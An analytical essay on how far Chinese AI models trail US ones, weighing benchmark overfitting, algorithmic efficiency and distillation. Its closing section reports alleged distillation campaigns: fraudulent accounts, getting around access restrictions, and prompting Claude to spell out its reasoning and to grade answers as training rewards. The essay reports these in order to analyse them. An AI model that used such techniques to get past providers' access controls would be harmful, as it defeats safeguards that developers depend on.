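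The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad was a fresh test for the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1. The model scored 2.9 out of 42, compared with 5.0 for Grok 4, 6.0 for o4-mini, 7.0 for o3 and 13.3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 scored 16.0, but OpenAI released it after the contest. Two judges marked each proof independently without knowing which model had written it. DeepSeek-R1 was clearly behind, but the test had only six problems, and it included no US model from 2024 that would allow the gap to be converted into months.

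Contests also become less useful as models improve. Balunovic and colleagues expected contests that score only final answers to be saturated as early as 2026, though a saturated contest can still reveal contamination.

### PortBench and SWE-bench Verified

PortBench tests whether a model can rewrite a working command-line program in another programming language. The score is the highest percentage of hidden test cases that the rewritten program passes. The version of SWE-bench Verified that CAISI uses consists of 489 real bugs from 12 open-source projects.

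These are the two scores for every model that CAISI listed in May or July 2026. The last column divides the model's odds of success on SWE-bench Verified by its odds on PortBench, because a drop from 90 to 80 per cent is larger in relative terms than a drop from 60 to 50:

| Model | Developer's country | SWE-bench Verified | PortBench | Drop in points | Odds fall by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
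| GPT-5.5 | US | 81% | 78% | 3 | 1.2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | US | 89.6% | 80.1% | 9.5 | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | US | 79% | 60% | 19 | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | US | 87.1% | 60.7% | 26.4 | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | China | 74% | 44% | 30 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | US | 73% | 41% | 32 | 3.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | China | 75.3% | 41.7% | 33.6 | 4.3 |

The two Chinese models' scores drop sharply, and CAISI contrasts their results on its private test with the developers' claims. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on PortBench. GLM-5.2 was also 12 points behind Opus 4.8 when CAISI ran the public test, so Z.ai's claim probably resulted more from its choice of tests and conditions than from leaked questions.

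GPT-5.4 mini, a small US model, is the most useful comparison for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The two were one point apart on SWE-bench Verified, and on PortBench DeepSeek's model fell 30 points and OpenAI's fell 32. If the drop proved that DeepSeek's model had trained on the public test, it would prove the same about OpenAI's. A simpler explanation is that PortBench is harder and separates strong from middling models more sharply, as a benchmark with a steep slope does on the ECI. Models with similar scores on SWE-bench Verified would then have very different scores on PortBench, even without contamination.

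Anthropic's results also fit poorly with the idea that drops are a sign of Chinese overfitting. Opus 4.8 scored 8 points higher than Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified but less than one point higher on PortBench. It beat GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified, which is public, but trailed it by 17 points on PortBench, which is private. Either Anthropic improved its models mainly at tasks like those in SWE-bench, or OpenAI's largest model is unusually good at rewriting programs. Either explanation could also apply to the Chinese models' results.

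This comparison doesn't rule out overfitting by DeepSeek, because GPT-5.4 mini may be overfitted too. If both models' public scores were inflated by the same amount, their drops would match and the comparison would not detect the inflation. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would still be correctly matched with a US model of equal strength, though, and the estimated lag would be wrong only if the larger US frontier models were less overfitted than GPT-5.4 mini.

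PortBench alone also gives only a minimum lag for the Chinese models. The oldest US model with a published score is Opus 4.6, from 5 February 2026, and both Chinese models scored below it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was therefore at least 2.6 months behind on this test when it came out, and GLM-5.2 at least 4.3 months. Finding the maximum lag would require PortBench scores for older US models, such as GPT-5.

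Estimates of the software lag from before 2026 lack even this check. CAISI's November 2025 evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking reported results for only one software test, SWE-bench Verified. K2 Thinking scored 56.2 per cent and GPT-5 scored 63.0, a gap of 7 points. The gap between DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 on that test the following spring was also 7 points. These figures don't show whether a private test would have found as wide a gap between the earlier pair as one did between the later pair.

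### ARC-AGI-2's semi-private puzzles

CAISI's other held-out test in May was the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2, in which a model has to work out the rule behind a puzzle from a few examples. The set is called semi-private because the ARC Prize Foundation, which created the test, has not published the puzzles, but a limited number of outside parties may have seen them. GPT-5.5 solved 79 per cent of the puzzles, Opus 4.6 solved 63 per cent and DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 46 per cent.

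The result is good evidence that DeepSeek's model is weaker on unfamiliar puzzles, but hardly evidence of overfitting. CAISI did not report scores on a public set of similar puzzles, so any drop on the unfamiliar ones cannot be measured. Technical problems also left it without a score for GPT-5.4 mini, a small US model. If that model had scored about 46 per cent, the gap would look like an ordinary difference in strength, while a score near Opus 4.6's 63 would have suggested a specific weakness in DeepSeek's model.

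### What a sound test needs

The questions on the new test should be as hard as those on the old one. GSM1k met this condition, and Balunovic and colleagues used human results to adjust for differences in difficulty. PortBench does neither. Rewriting a whole program is a different task from repairing a fault in one, so part of every model's drop in score comes from the change of task. A better test for contamination would use new faults from the same 12 software projects, dated after the models' training data ended, and the same scoring rule.

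The comparison also needs several Chinese models and several US models with about the same scores on the old test. CAISI's data have just one such US model to compare with the two Chinese models, so we can't separate a difference between the countries from the practices of one company.

All the models should use the same scaffolding, or agent program, and the same token budget. CAISI did this within each test, but gave models twice as large a budget on PortBench as on SWE-bench Verified. It counted output tokens in full towards the budget, new input at 23 per cent, and all input, including repeats, at 2 per cent. A model that writes long chains of reasoning would use up this budget sooner, and could then score lower on long tasks for reasons unrelated to contamination. CAISI did not publish how often each model ran out.

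More than one organisation should write the questions and run the tests. CAISI wrote PortBench, ran it and interpreted the results. Outsiders can't check the hidden test cases for errors or see whether some languages or types of program favour particular models. CAISI says it plans to publish a detailed description. Balunovic and colleagues raise the same objection to private benchmarks in general and add that the benchmarks' owners may give only some companies access.

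Held-out questions can also be less than fully secret. Zhang and colleagues had to send their unpublished questions to the developers of closed models to test them, though they believed that developers do not usually train on such data. CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers but reached OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services, so PortBench is more strictly held out for the Chinese models than for the US ones. There is no sign that any company trained on the questions, but an independent reviewer would want to rule it out.

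Zhang and colleagues kept the GSM1k questions private at first but committed to publishing them by June 2025, or earlier if three open models from different families reached 95 per cent. They also withheld a few questions from all developers, to check for leaks through testing. The whole set cost about $180,000, including the checks on difficulty, which is little compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

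A single test may also be too small to give a precise estimate, whoever runs it. In a later assessment, CAISI gave a wider margin of error for Kimi K3's overall cyber ability than for other models', because the estimate relied on one benchmark with 41 tasks.

### How many months overfitting could add

CAISI's scores allow a rough estimate for software. On its scale, a model's drop between the two tests is:

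drop = 400 × log₁₀ (odds on SWE-bench Verified ÷ odds on PortBench)

If a Chinese model's score drops more than a US model's on a fresh or held-out test, the difference between the two drops is an estimate of how much more the public test inflated the Chinese score. Dividing that difference by the US frontier's monthly gain converts it to months. The US frontier gained about 54 points a month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, if GPT-5 was at DeepSeek-V4-Pro's level, as CAISI concluded.

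| Chinese model | US model for comparison | Excess drop (points) | Added lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | −12 | −0.2 months |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | 64 | 1.2 months |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.5 | 192 | 3.5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.4 mini | 16 | 0.3 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | −4 | −0.1 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Mythos Preview | 120 | 2.2 months |
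| GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | 220 | 4.1 months |

The comparisons with GPT-5.4 mini deserve the most weight, because its score on the public test was closest to the Chinese models' scores. They suggest that overfitting adds almost nothing. The comparisons with GPT-5.5 give the largest figures, but these also reflect that PortBench separates strong models from weaker ones more sharply, so they are better read as an upper limit on overfitting.

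Sampling error alone makes the small figures uncertain. CAISI's margins for DeepSeek-V4-Pro are 5.4 points on PortBench and 2.8 on SWE-bench Verified. If those are standard errors and GPT-5.4 mini's are similar, the excess drop has a standard error of about 65 points, or 1.2 months. The 95 per cent interval for that comparison is then roughly −2.6 to 2.2 months. The conversion is also approximate, because the formula treats a score as the chance of solving a task, but both tests give partial credit.

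These figures cover only software, and they would affect an overall index less if the other subjects showed no overfitting. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's overfitting is hard to see on the two general indices. Epoch AI's ECI draws on many public benchmarks, while the unpublished ARC-AGI-2 puzzles alone made up a fifth of the weight in CAISI's May evaluation. If the model's public scores were badly inflated, CAISI should have placed it much further behind than Epoch AI did, but both found it close to GPT-5. This agreement is only a partial check, because the ECI also includes some unpublished questions.

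By contrast, Ihle found a lag of eight to ten months on his unpublished tests, one to three months longer than Epoch AI's average of seven. Overfitting may not explain all of that difference, because he may have tested different skills or dated the models differently. Chinese models also do not always fall further behind on unpublished tests. Kimi K3, for example, came second on Artificial Analysis's private office tasks.

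Later in 2026, Artificial Analysis added benchmarks to its index, and Chinese models fell slightly further behind on them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. One of them, Omniscience, tracks how often a model is likely to make up facts. Developers tuning their models to the old index would have had less reason to prepare for it. But stronger US models came out at the same time, and a model can often make up facts without being overfitted to other benchmarks. The article gives no scores that would separate these effects.

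Overfitting probably shortens the measured capability lag by zero to two months. That range is a judgement based on a handful of models, tested mostly in one subject, and the effect could be three or four months. Even a four-month effect would leave more than half of the nine-month difference between the compute lag and the capability lag unexplained.

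## Why algorithmic progress shortens the capability lag

Overfitting probably explains no more than about two of the nine months between the compute lag and the capability lag. Better training methods could explain most of the rest, even if Chinese developers had invented none of them. Developers need less compute every year to reach a given level of performance, so a Chinese company can match an older US model with less compute than it took to train that model.

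### Effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a training method needs to reach a given performance. If a new method gets the same score as an old one with a third of the compute, it is three times as efficient. Effective compute combines efficiency with the size of the run:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

A run of 10²⁵ FLOP with the new method has the same effective compute as a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the old one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also counts efficiency gains from better training data, such as cleaner text and better practice problems, as algorithmic progress.

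### The lag as a weighted average

Suppose that a model's capability depends only on its effective compute. US training compute grows at a steady rate c and US algorithmic efficiency at a steady rate a, both measured as natural logarithms per year. Let Lc be the compute lag. Let d be the algorithmic delay, which is how long ago US methods were as efficient as Chinese methods are now. The capability lag L then follows in four steps:

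1. The Chinese run uses as much compute as the US frontier did at a time Lc ago. US compute has since grown by c × Lc on the logarithmic scale.
2. Chinese methods are as efficient as US methods were at a time d ago. US efficiency has since grown by a × d.
3. Multiplying two quantities adds their logarithms, so the gap in effective compute is c × Lc + a × d.
4. US effective compute grows by c + a every year, so the time US developers took to cover this gap is:

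L = (c × Lc + a × d) / (c + a)

The capability lag is a weighted average of the compute lag and the algorithmic delay, with more weight on the input that grows faster. The growth rates of Chinese developers do not enter the calculation, because the lag measures how long ago US models had the capability that Chinese models have now.

When compute grows 4.8x a year (c = ln 4.8 = 1.57), a tenfold compute gap is a lag of 17.6 months. If efficiency also triples every year (a = ln 3 = 1.10), the capability lag is 10.4 months when both countries have equally good methods (d = 0) and 12.8 months when Chinese methods are six months behind. If efficiency instead improves sixfold a year (a = ln 6 = 1.79), the capability lag with equally good methods is 8.2 months.

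This table assumes equally good methods throughout. The first column of lags uses the trends of January 2025, when the compute gap was about 8.4-fold:

| Gain in efficiency per year | Compute lag of 16.3 months | Compute lag of 17.6 months | Compute lag of 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3 | 17.6 | 30.0 |
| 3x | 9.6 | 10.4 | 17.6 |
| 6x | 7.6 | 8.2 | 14.0 |
| 16x | 5.9 | 6.4 | 10.8 |
| 60x | 4.5 | 4.9 | 8.3 |

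With the January 2025 compute lag, a sixfold annual gain in algorithmic efficiency gives a capability lag within a month of the measured average of seven months, while a threefold gain gives one that is two and a half months too long. Over seven months, US effective compute would grow 4.7-fold at the slower rate and 7.1-fold at the faster one. To be only seven months behind with an 8.4-fold compute gap, Chinese developers would have had to get more out of each FLOP than US developers did at the same date: 1.8 times as much at the slower rate, or 1.2 times as much at the faster one.

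A compute lag of 30 months, like the one between Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, is much harder to reconcile with a capability lag of seven months. Even if algorithmic efficiency rose 60-fold a year, the expected capability lag would still be more than eight months. If it rose threefold a year, Chinese developers would need to be about 11 times as efficient as US ones to explain the seven-month lag. Something else would have to contribute, and one other cause in this comparison is probably that Grok 4 performed poorly for its size.

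The formula relies on three simplifying assumptions: capability can be represented as a single number, rates are steady, and a better method helps small and large training runs equally. The last two are the most doubtful.

### How fast training methods improve

The ECI's designers have estimated the rate themselves. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted this relation to models whose compute they knew:

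capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the capability gained from more compute, and b reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. Newer models usually have both more compute and better methods, so a simple comparison can't separate their effects. The researchers therefore estimated k from families of models that one developer had trained in the same way at different sizes. They had enough data for three families, all from Meta (Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1), with four models in each. The average k was 0.168.

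With k fixed, the calculated b for the other models rose by 0.297 a year at the frontier. Matching that gain with compute alone would take exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about six times as much compute, so the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year. The frontier rose by 0.55 a year in total on the same scale, so better methods accounted for slightly more than half of the progress.

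The sixfold estimate is very uncertain, with a range from 1x to 50x, mainly because the three families give different values of k. The researchers also tried other approaches, and each implies a different capability lag for the 8.4-fold compute gap:

| How Ho and colleagues estimated the gain | Gain in efficiency per year | Capability lag with equally good methods |
|---|---|---|
| k from all models with known compute | 2.7x | 10.0 months |
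| k from Llama 2 only | 4x | 8.6 months |
| k from Llama only | 5x | 8.0 months |
| k averaged over the three families | 6x | 7.6 months |
| Tracking the least compute needed for a given capability | 10x (median) | 6.6 months |
| k from Llama 3.1 only | 20x | 5.6 months |

The 2.7x estimate is probably too low, because it counts some of the gains from better methods as gains from compute. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the 20x estimate from Llama 3.1 but found no strong reason to exclude it. Although the highest rate in the table is more than seven times the lowest, the longest lag is less than twice the shortest.

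Algorithmic progress shared by both countries shortens the lag in months but does not narrow the capability gap. By the formula for capability, an 8.4-fold compute gap produces a capability gap of 0.168 × ln 8.4, or 0.36 units, however fast methods improve. That is about 8.5 points on the ECI, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart on the researchers' scale and 20 points apart on the ECI.

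The measured gap at the end of 2025 was very close to this. In Epoch AI's scores for models released up to December of that year, Gemini 3 Pro led the best Chinese model, Qwen3-Max, by 8.7 points. The close match is partly luck, since the gap was only three points just after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and predictions using the values of k from the three Llama families range from six to ten points.

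Most estimates by other researchers are lower than sixfold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the gain at two to six times a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three figures near the bottom of that range:

- an Epoch AI estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, or 2.8x a year
- a guess of about 4x a year by Amodei in 2025
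- about 3x a year from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which infers efficiency from the falling price of running open models

Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives the lowest estimate of algorithmic progress, about 1.6x a year with the data and model size held fixed. With that estimate, the 8.4-fold compute gap would correspond to a capability lag of 12.5 months.

These numbers measure different things. The price-based figure covers running models, not training them, and Gundlach's deliberately excludes gains from better data. Epoch AI thinks better data may account for much of the progress. At 10x a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, although the two designs do not look very different. Heavily filtered text and text written by other models could explain part of that gain. Epoch's best guess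 for all training, including post-training, is still 10x a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2x to 50x.

The rate has probably not been steady either. Ho and colleagues found that the frontier rose by 0.35 units a year until early 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards. If k stayed at 0.168 and compute kept growing 4.8x a year, the annual efficiency gain must have risen from 1.7x to about 13x. The same 8.4-fold compute gap would then mean a lag of 12 months at the older pace and six at the newer one. Epoch AI dates a similar acceleration on the ECI to April 2024 and notes that it roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. But reasoning models use more compute when they answer, so not all of the acceleration comes from better training efficiency.

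### Catch-up progress

All but one of the estimates in the last table measure how much the strongest models gain from better methods. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute followers need to match a capability level that others have already reached. It can be faster than progress at the frontier because followers can use published methods and the outputs of stronger models.

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The paper combines Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores on the Artificial Analysis index for models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several score thresholds, it identifies the models that reached the threshold with less compute than any earlier model. A line through those models gives the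 rate at which the required compute fell. The median rate across thresholds was 16x a year, and a weighted average was about 60x.

The catch-up rate can replace a in the formula for the lag, with d set to zero, because it already describes the most efficient followers. The 8.4-fold compute gap then gives a capability lag of 5.9 months at a catch-up rate of 16x and 4.5 months at 60x. Both are shorter than the seven months Epoch measured, so either Chinese developers were usually a few months behind the most efficient methods or the catch-up estimates are too high.

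These estimates are probably too high. The rates at individual thresholds ranged from 2x to about 30,000x a year, and a few models can determine the fitted trend. Ho and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. If compute requirements fell that much every month, they would fall by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million, in a year.

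In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one critic suspected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B were driving the result. The author removed both and still got a median of 16x, though the average fell to 44x. The critic accepted this but noted that newer models are more likely to have trained for the benchmarks, which makes catch-up look faster than it is. The critic still predicted that the compute needed for a fixed score would fall about 13-fold in the following year. The author expected 20x, with an 80 per cent interval from 2x to 200x.

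Two Alibaba models illustrate such a rate. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the compute to train, and scored higher. That is a reduction in training compute of about 40x a year. The two were about equally capable before post-training, so Alibaba saved training compute. But the newer model's higher scores came partly from long reasoning before it answers, which takes extra compute and makes it more expensive to run than the older one.

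Epoch AI's figures suggest that Chinese models have also caught up with US ones at roughly MIRI's median rate. Fourteen months after GPT-4, DeepSeek-V2 scored within half a point of it on the ECI with about a twentieth of the compute, which implies that the compute needed for similar capability fell 14x a year. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came within a point of GPT-5 after eight and a half months with about a seventh of the compute, or 15x a year. But the US compute estimates are uncertain. If GPT-4 took only a tenth of its estimated compute, which the estimate's confidence grade allows, the rate for DeepSeek-V2 would be 1.9x a year.

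### Why copying costs less than discovery

The capability lag L is an average of the compute lag Lc and the algorithmic delay d. If the compute lag is longer than seven months, the capability lag can be seven months only if Chinese methods are less than seven months behind. Chinese developers must therefore have learned new methods quickly or invented equally good ones.

A company that copies a method can skip the discoverer's failed experiments. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because after one laboratory makes a breakthrough, others know it is possible and put their effort into reproducing it.

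The essay's example from outside language models is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. Within seven months, a small academic team that knew only the outline of the design came close to reproducing it with a system called RoseTTAFold. RoseTTAFold used roughly half the compute but scored 80 per cent on a standard accuracy measure, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90, so the result did not show that it was more efficient.

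Reasoning models matter most for the lag. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later, which scored four ECI points higher than o1-preview. Epoch AI estimates that R1 used a tenth of the training compute of the full version of o1, although it calls the o1 figure a speculative guess. If four months were the typical delay for new methods, the formula would add about two months to the capability lag.

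Developers can't realistically copy a rival's method without any delay, even if it is fully public. A developer that learned the method on the day of release would still have to train a new model, which Epoch AI suggests might take three months, while the rival kept improving. MiniMax and Z.ai also have large experiment budgets, which suggests that copying replaces only part of the research.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of efficiency gains. More developers can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and every developer gets better performance from the same spending (the performance effect). Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, partly because chips also became cheaper. Small developers gained access to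 that level, but the companies with the most compute used the same improvements to move further ahead.

The paper also explains why the delay might grow. OpenAI published the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of these for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues expected new methods to spread mainly through leaks, staff who change employers, and independent invention. DeepSeek reproduced reasoning quickly, which suggests that withholding the details did not protect that advance for long. Smaller improvements may be easier to hide, because outsiders do not know to look for them.

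Chinese laboratories can now also buy training material from US data companies, according to *GLM-5.3*, from the AI research newsletter Interconnects. This material possibly includes many of the same reinforcement-learning environments that US developers use, which are simulated tasks with automatic scoring in which a model can practise. The newsletter's account is based partly on rumour, and the size of this market is unclear.

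### What Chinese developers did

DeepSeek's best-known design choice is mixture-of-experts, which in DeepSeek-V3 uses only about an eighteenth of the model's parameters for each token. The efficiency gain is much smaller than 18-fold, because a conventional model with far fewer parameters could perform as well. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate of about twofold from earlier research. If Chinese developers alone had this advantage, it would shorten their capability lag by about three months.

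DeepSeek took the approach further with V4-Pro, which uses one parameter in 33. At V3's proportion, V4-Pro would have needed 1.8 times as much compute for the same amount of text.

Another method is to make attention more efficient. Attention is the part of a language model that relates each token to the ones before it. In its original form, the number of token pairs grows with the square of the text's length, so a text of 1,000 tokens has about half a million pairs and one of 100,000 tokens has five billion. Developers can reduce the computation by having the model compare each token with only the most relevant earlier ones. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (MLA) instead reduces the memory needed for information about earlier tokens by storing it in compressed form.

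Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, told Osmonbekov that Chinese laboratories had cut the complexity of attention calculations by an order of magnitude, and that scarce chips had forced them to look for such methods. The saving applies only to the attention part of a training run. It hardly affects the training compute listed in databases, because the usual formula of six operations per active parameter per token leaves out the operations that compare pairs of tokens. More efficient attention mostly helps with long texts and with running the finished model, which frees chips for other work.

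Low-precision training also does not reduce the number of operations. DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for part of V3's training, which let its chips do more operations per second. This raises the first term in the formula for effective compute, not the second. A company with few chips can do a larger run and shrink its compute lag, but it does not get more performance from each FLOP.

Together with better data and post-training, such methods have contributed more to DeepSeek's recent progress than the size of its runs. V4-Pro scored about ten ECI points higher than R1 did 15 months earlier, and used 2.4 times as much compute. With k at 0.168, the extra compute accounts for about 3.5 points. The other six or so, nearly two-thirds of the gain, came from other sources and are equivalent to an efficiency gain of about 3.5x a year. That is well below the catch-up rates because it measures how DeepSeek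 improved on its own earlier work, not how little compute it needed to match another developer's.

Post-training was the main source of progress at Z.ai. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai says the only change was more post-training, with more environments, more varied tasks and more compute. Interconnects reports that GLM-5.3, with about 750 billion parameters, outscored Kimi K3, a much larger model, on many benchmarks. DeepSeek contributed a widely used method for this kind of training, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and training makes it more likely to produce attempts like those that scored above the group's average.

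GLM-5.3 also shows a weakness in the efficiency estimates. It used the same pre-training compute as GLM-5.2, so in a database that counts only pre-training, the whole improvement would look like algorithmic progress, even though some of it came from extra post-training compute. MIRI's figures also mostly leave out post-training, although their author thinks it was a small share of compute for most of the models studied.

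Interconnects also offers less technical reasons for Z.ai's results. The company may use its compute more efficiently than OpenAI or Anthropic, though the newsletter gives no figure. GLM-5.3 is also probably narrower than its US rivals, and its developers did not have to train it to handle images. A company that improves fewer skills can put more compute into each one, which would raise its scores on benchmarks of those skills without any general advance in method.

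### The same methods with more compute

US developers can use all of these methods. Google trained a large mixture-of-experts model, GLaM, in 2021, and DeepSeek has published its own techniques for anyone to copy. Epoch AI argues that a method helps a developer with little compute to compete only if it helps that developer more than it helps rivals with more compute. A method that helps both equally leaves a tenfold compute gap unchanged.

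This is a strong objection to the idea that clever Chinese methods have closed the gap, but it does not affect the main result, which already assumes that both countries have the same methods. When algorithmic efficiency is rising, a constant tenfold compute gap is a shorter lag in months, because US developers reached the current Chinese level of effective compute more recently than they would have without those gains.

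The objection is more serious if US methods are better. Epoch AI thinks they are more likely to be better than worse, since the companies with the most compute can run more experiments and pay more for staff. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs. Having less compute can also help a company improve its methods, because trying an unusual design is less risky when training runs are small. But OpenAI and Google produced most of the largest advances, including modern language models and reasoning models. If Chinese methods were even three months behind, the formula would add 1.2 to 1.6 months to the lag.

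New methods may also help more at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models using the Transformer, the design behind current large language models, and the older LSTM (long short-term memory) network. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Because the Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run, a developer with more compute would gain more from adopting it.

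Chinese developers get algorithmic gains of this kind a full compute lag after US developers, because a developer benefits only when it reaches the necessary scale. Suppose that efficiency improves sixfold a year and half of that gain, measured in logarithms, depends on scale. With a compute lag of 16.3 months, the capability lag would be about 12 months instead of 7.6. If all of the gain depended on scale, algorithmic progress would not shorten the lag at all.

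Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88 per cent of the gains they could explain up to 2023 to two changes of this kind: the switch to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data. That share should not go into the formula for the present lag. Developers in both countries had adopted the Transformer before GPT-4, and Ho and colleagues measured the effect of compute within families of Transformers, so their k already includes the Transformer's advantage at scale. Most of the other improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested helped small and large models about equally.

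Their largest experiments also used less than a millionth of DeepSeek-V3's compute, so they had to extrapolate to larger scales. Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test whether efficiency gains depend on scale among frontier models. If the gains do depend on scale, a sixfold annual gain would not be enough to explain a seven-month lag, and Chinese developers would need a larger advantage from some other source.

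## Distillation and its effect on the measured lag

Distillation, in which a developer trains one model (the student) on the output of a stronger one (the teacher), may be a source of capability that estimates of training compute leave out, because they count only the operations in the student's own run. Distillation therefore shortens the capability lag without changing the compute lag.

### Answers, reasoning and judgements

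In the original method, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, the student model learns to match the teacher model's probabilities for the next word. If the teacher gives one word a 70 per cent chance and another 20 per cent, the student learns both numbers, not just the teacher's top choice. Anyone can compute these probabilities from an open-weight model, but users of closed models usually see only the text. Nathan Lambert, who writes the Interconnects newsletter, points out in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that today's distillation is mostly a form of synthetic data. A developer collects text from a stronger model and trains its own model to predict it.

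A student model trained on a teacher model's answers picks up the teacher's mistakes as well as its knowledge. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) sorted the tokens of a text by whether the teacher, or a baseline model trained without a teacher, had the correct token among its ten likeliest guesses. Where only the teacher did, the student's predictions improved by 30 to 40 per cent. Where both did, the student gained nothing, and where only the baseline did, the student's predictions got 55 to 65 per cent worse. This experiment used the teacher's probabilities in pre-training, but the same probably holds for training on text the teacher wrote. A student gains most from a teacher on things it would not have learned anyway, so copying should help less as the student approaches the teacher's level.

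The teacher's reasoning is more valuable than its final answers because it shows the student how to solve a problem, but US companies often hide the full reasoning of their closed models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind an answer it had already given. This reasoning may differ from how Claude reached the answer, but it can still be useful training text.

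The teacher can also grade the student's work. Anthropic found that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, with the grades serving as rewards for reinforcement learning. This works only if some of the student's attempts are better than others, so a student that solves a problem once in 50 attempts can learn from the grades, but one that never gets close can't. *Muted Distillation* (2026) describes a finer-grained version, in which an Alibaba model with 397 billion parameters scores every token that a student with 4 billion parameters writes.

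Distillation doesn't give the student the teacher's parameters or the equipment for large-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic thinks the student is also unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. The student also can't learn directly from anything the teacher refuses to write.

### The allegations and the denials

OpenAI began raising concerns privately soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, according to the Taipei Times (2026). On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to the US House committee on competition with China, accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on US models. The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat* quotes OpenAI as saying DeepSeek employees had got around OpenAI's access restrictions and written code to collect outputs for distillation.

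Anthropic gave numbers. On 23 February it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. On 10 June it wrote to two US senators about a larger campaign, which it blamed on operators affiliated with Alibaba. According to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026), that campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June. The last column of this table assumes that an exchange contains between 1,000 and 10,000 tokens:

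| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets | Implied tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading, rewording of politically sensitive answers | 0.15 to 1.5 billion |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | use of tools, coding, computer use, vision | 3.4 to 34 billion |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding and use of tools | 13 to 130 billion |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | software engineering, reasoning over many steps | 29 to 290 billion |

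The US government joined in on 23 April, when Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused groups based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" distillation in a memo reported by Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In July he wrote that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3. On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), also listed the US models that some of the companies had used.

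China's embassy in Washington called the April accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. In September the Chinese foreign ministry called the agencies' accusations "groundless" and attributed China's progress to self-reliance, Osmonbekov reports. None of the six companies immediately answered Bloomberg's questions about the agencies' report, according to Shepard's (2026) *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*.

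Outsiders can't check Anthropic's counts. The company competes with the developers it accuses and supports export controls, and it argues that unseen distillation makes those controls look less effective than they are. But it describes specific evidence, saying that it traced the DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers, matched request data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and checked the timing of MiniMax's campaign against its product plans. OpenAI separately accused DeepSeek, based on its own observations.

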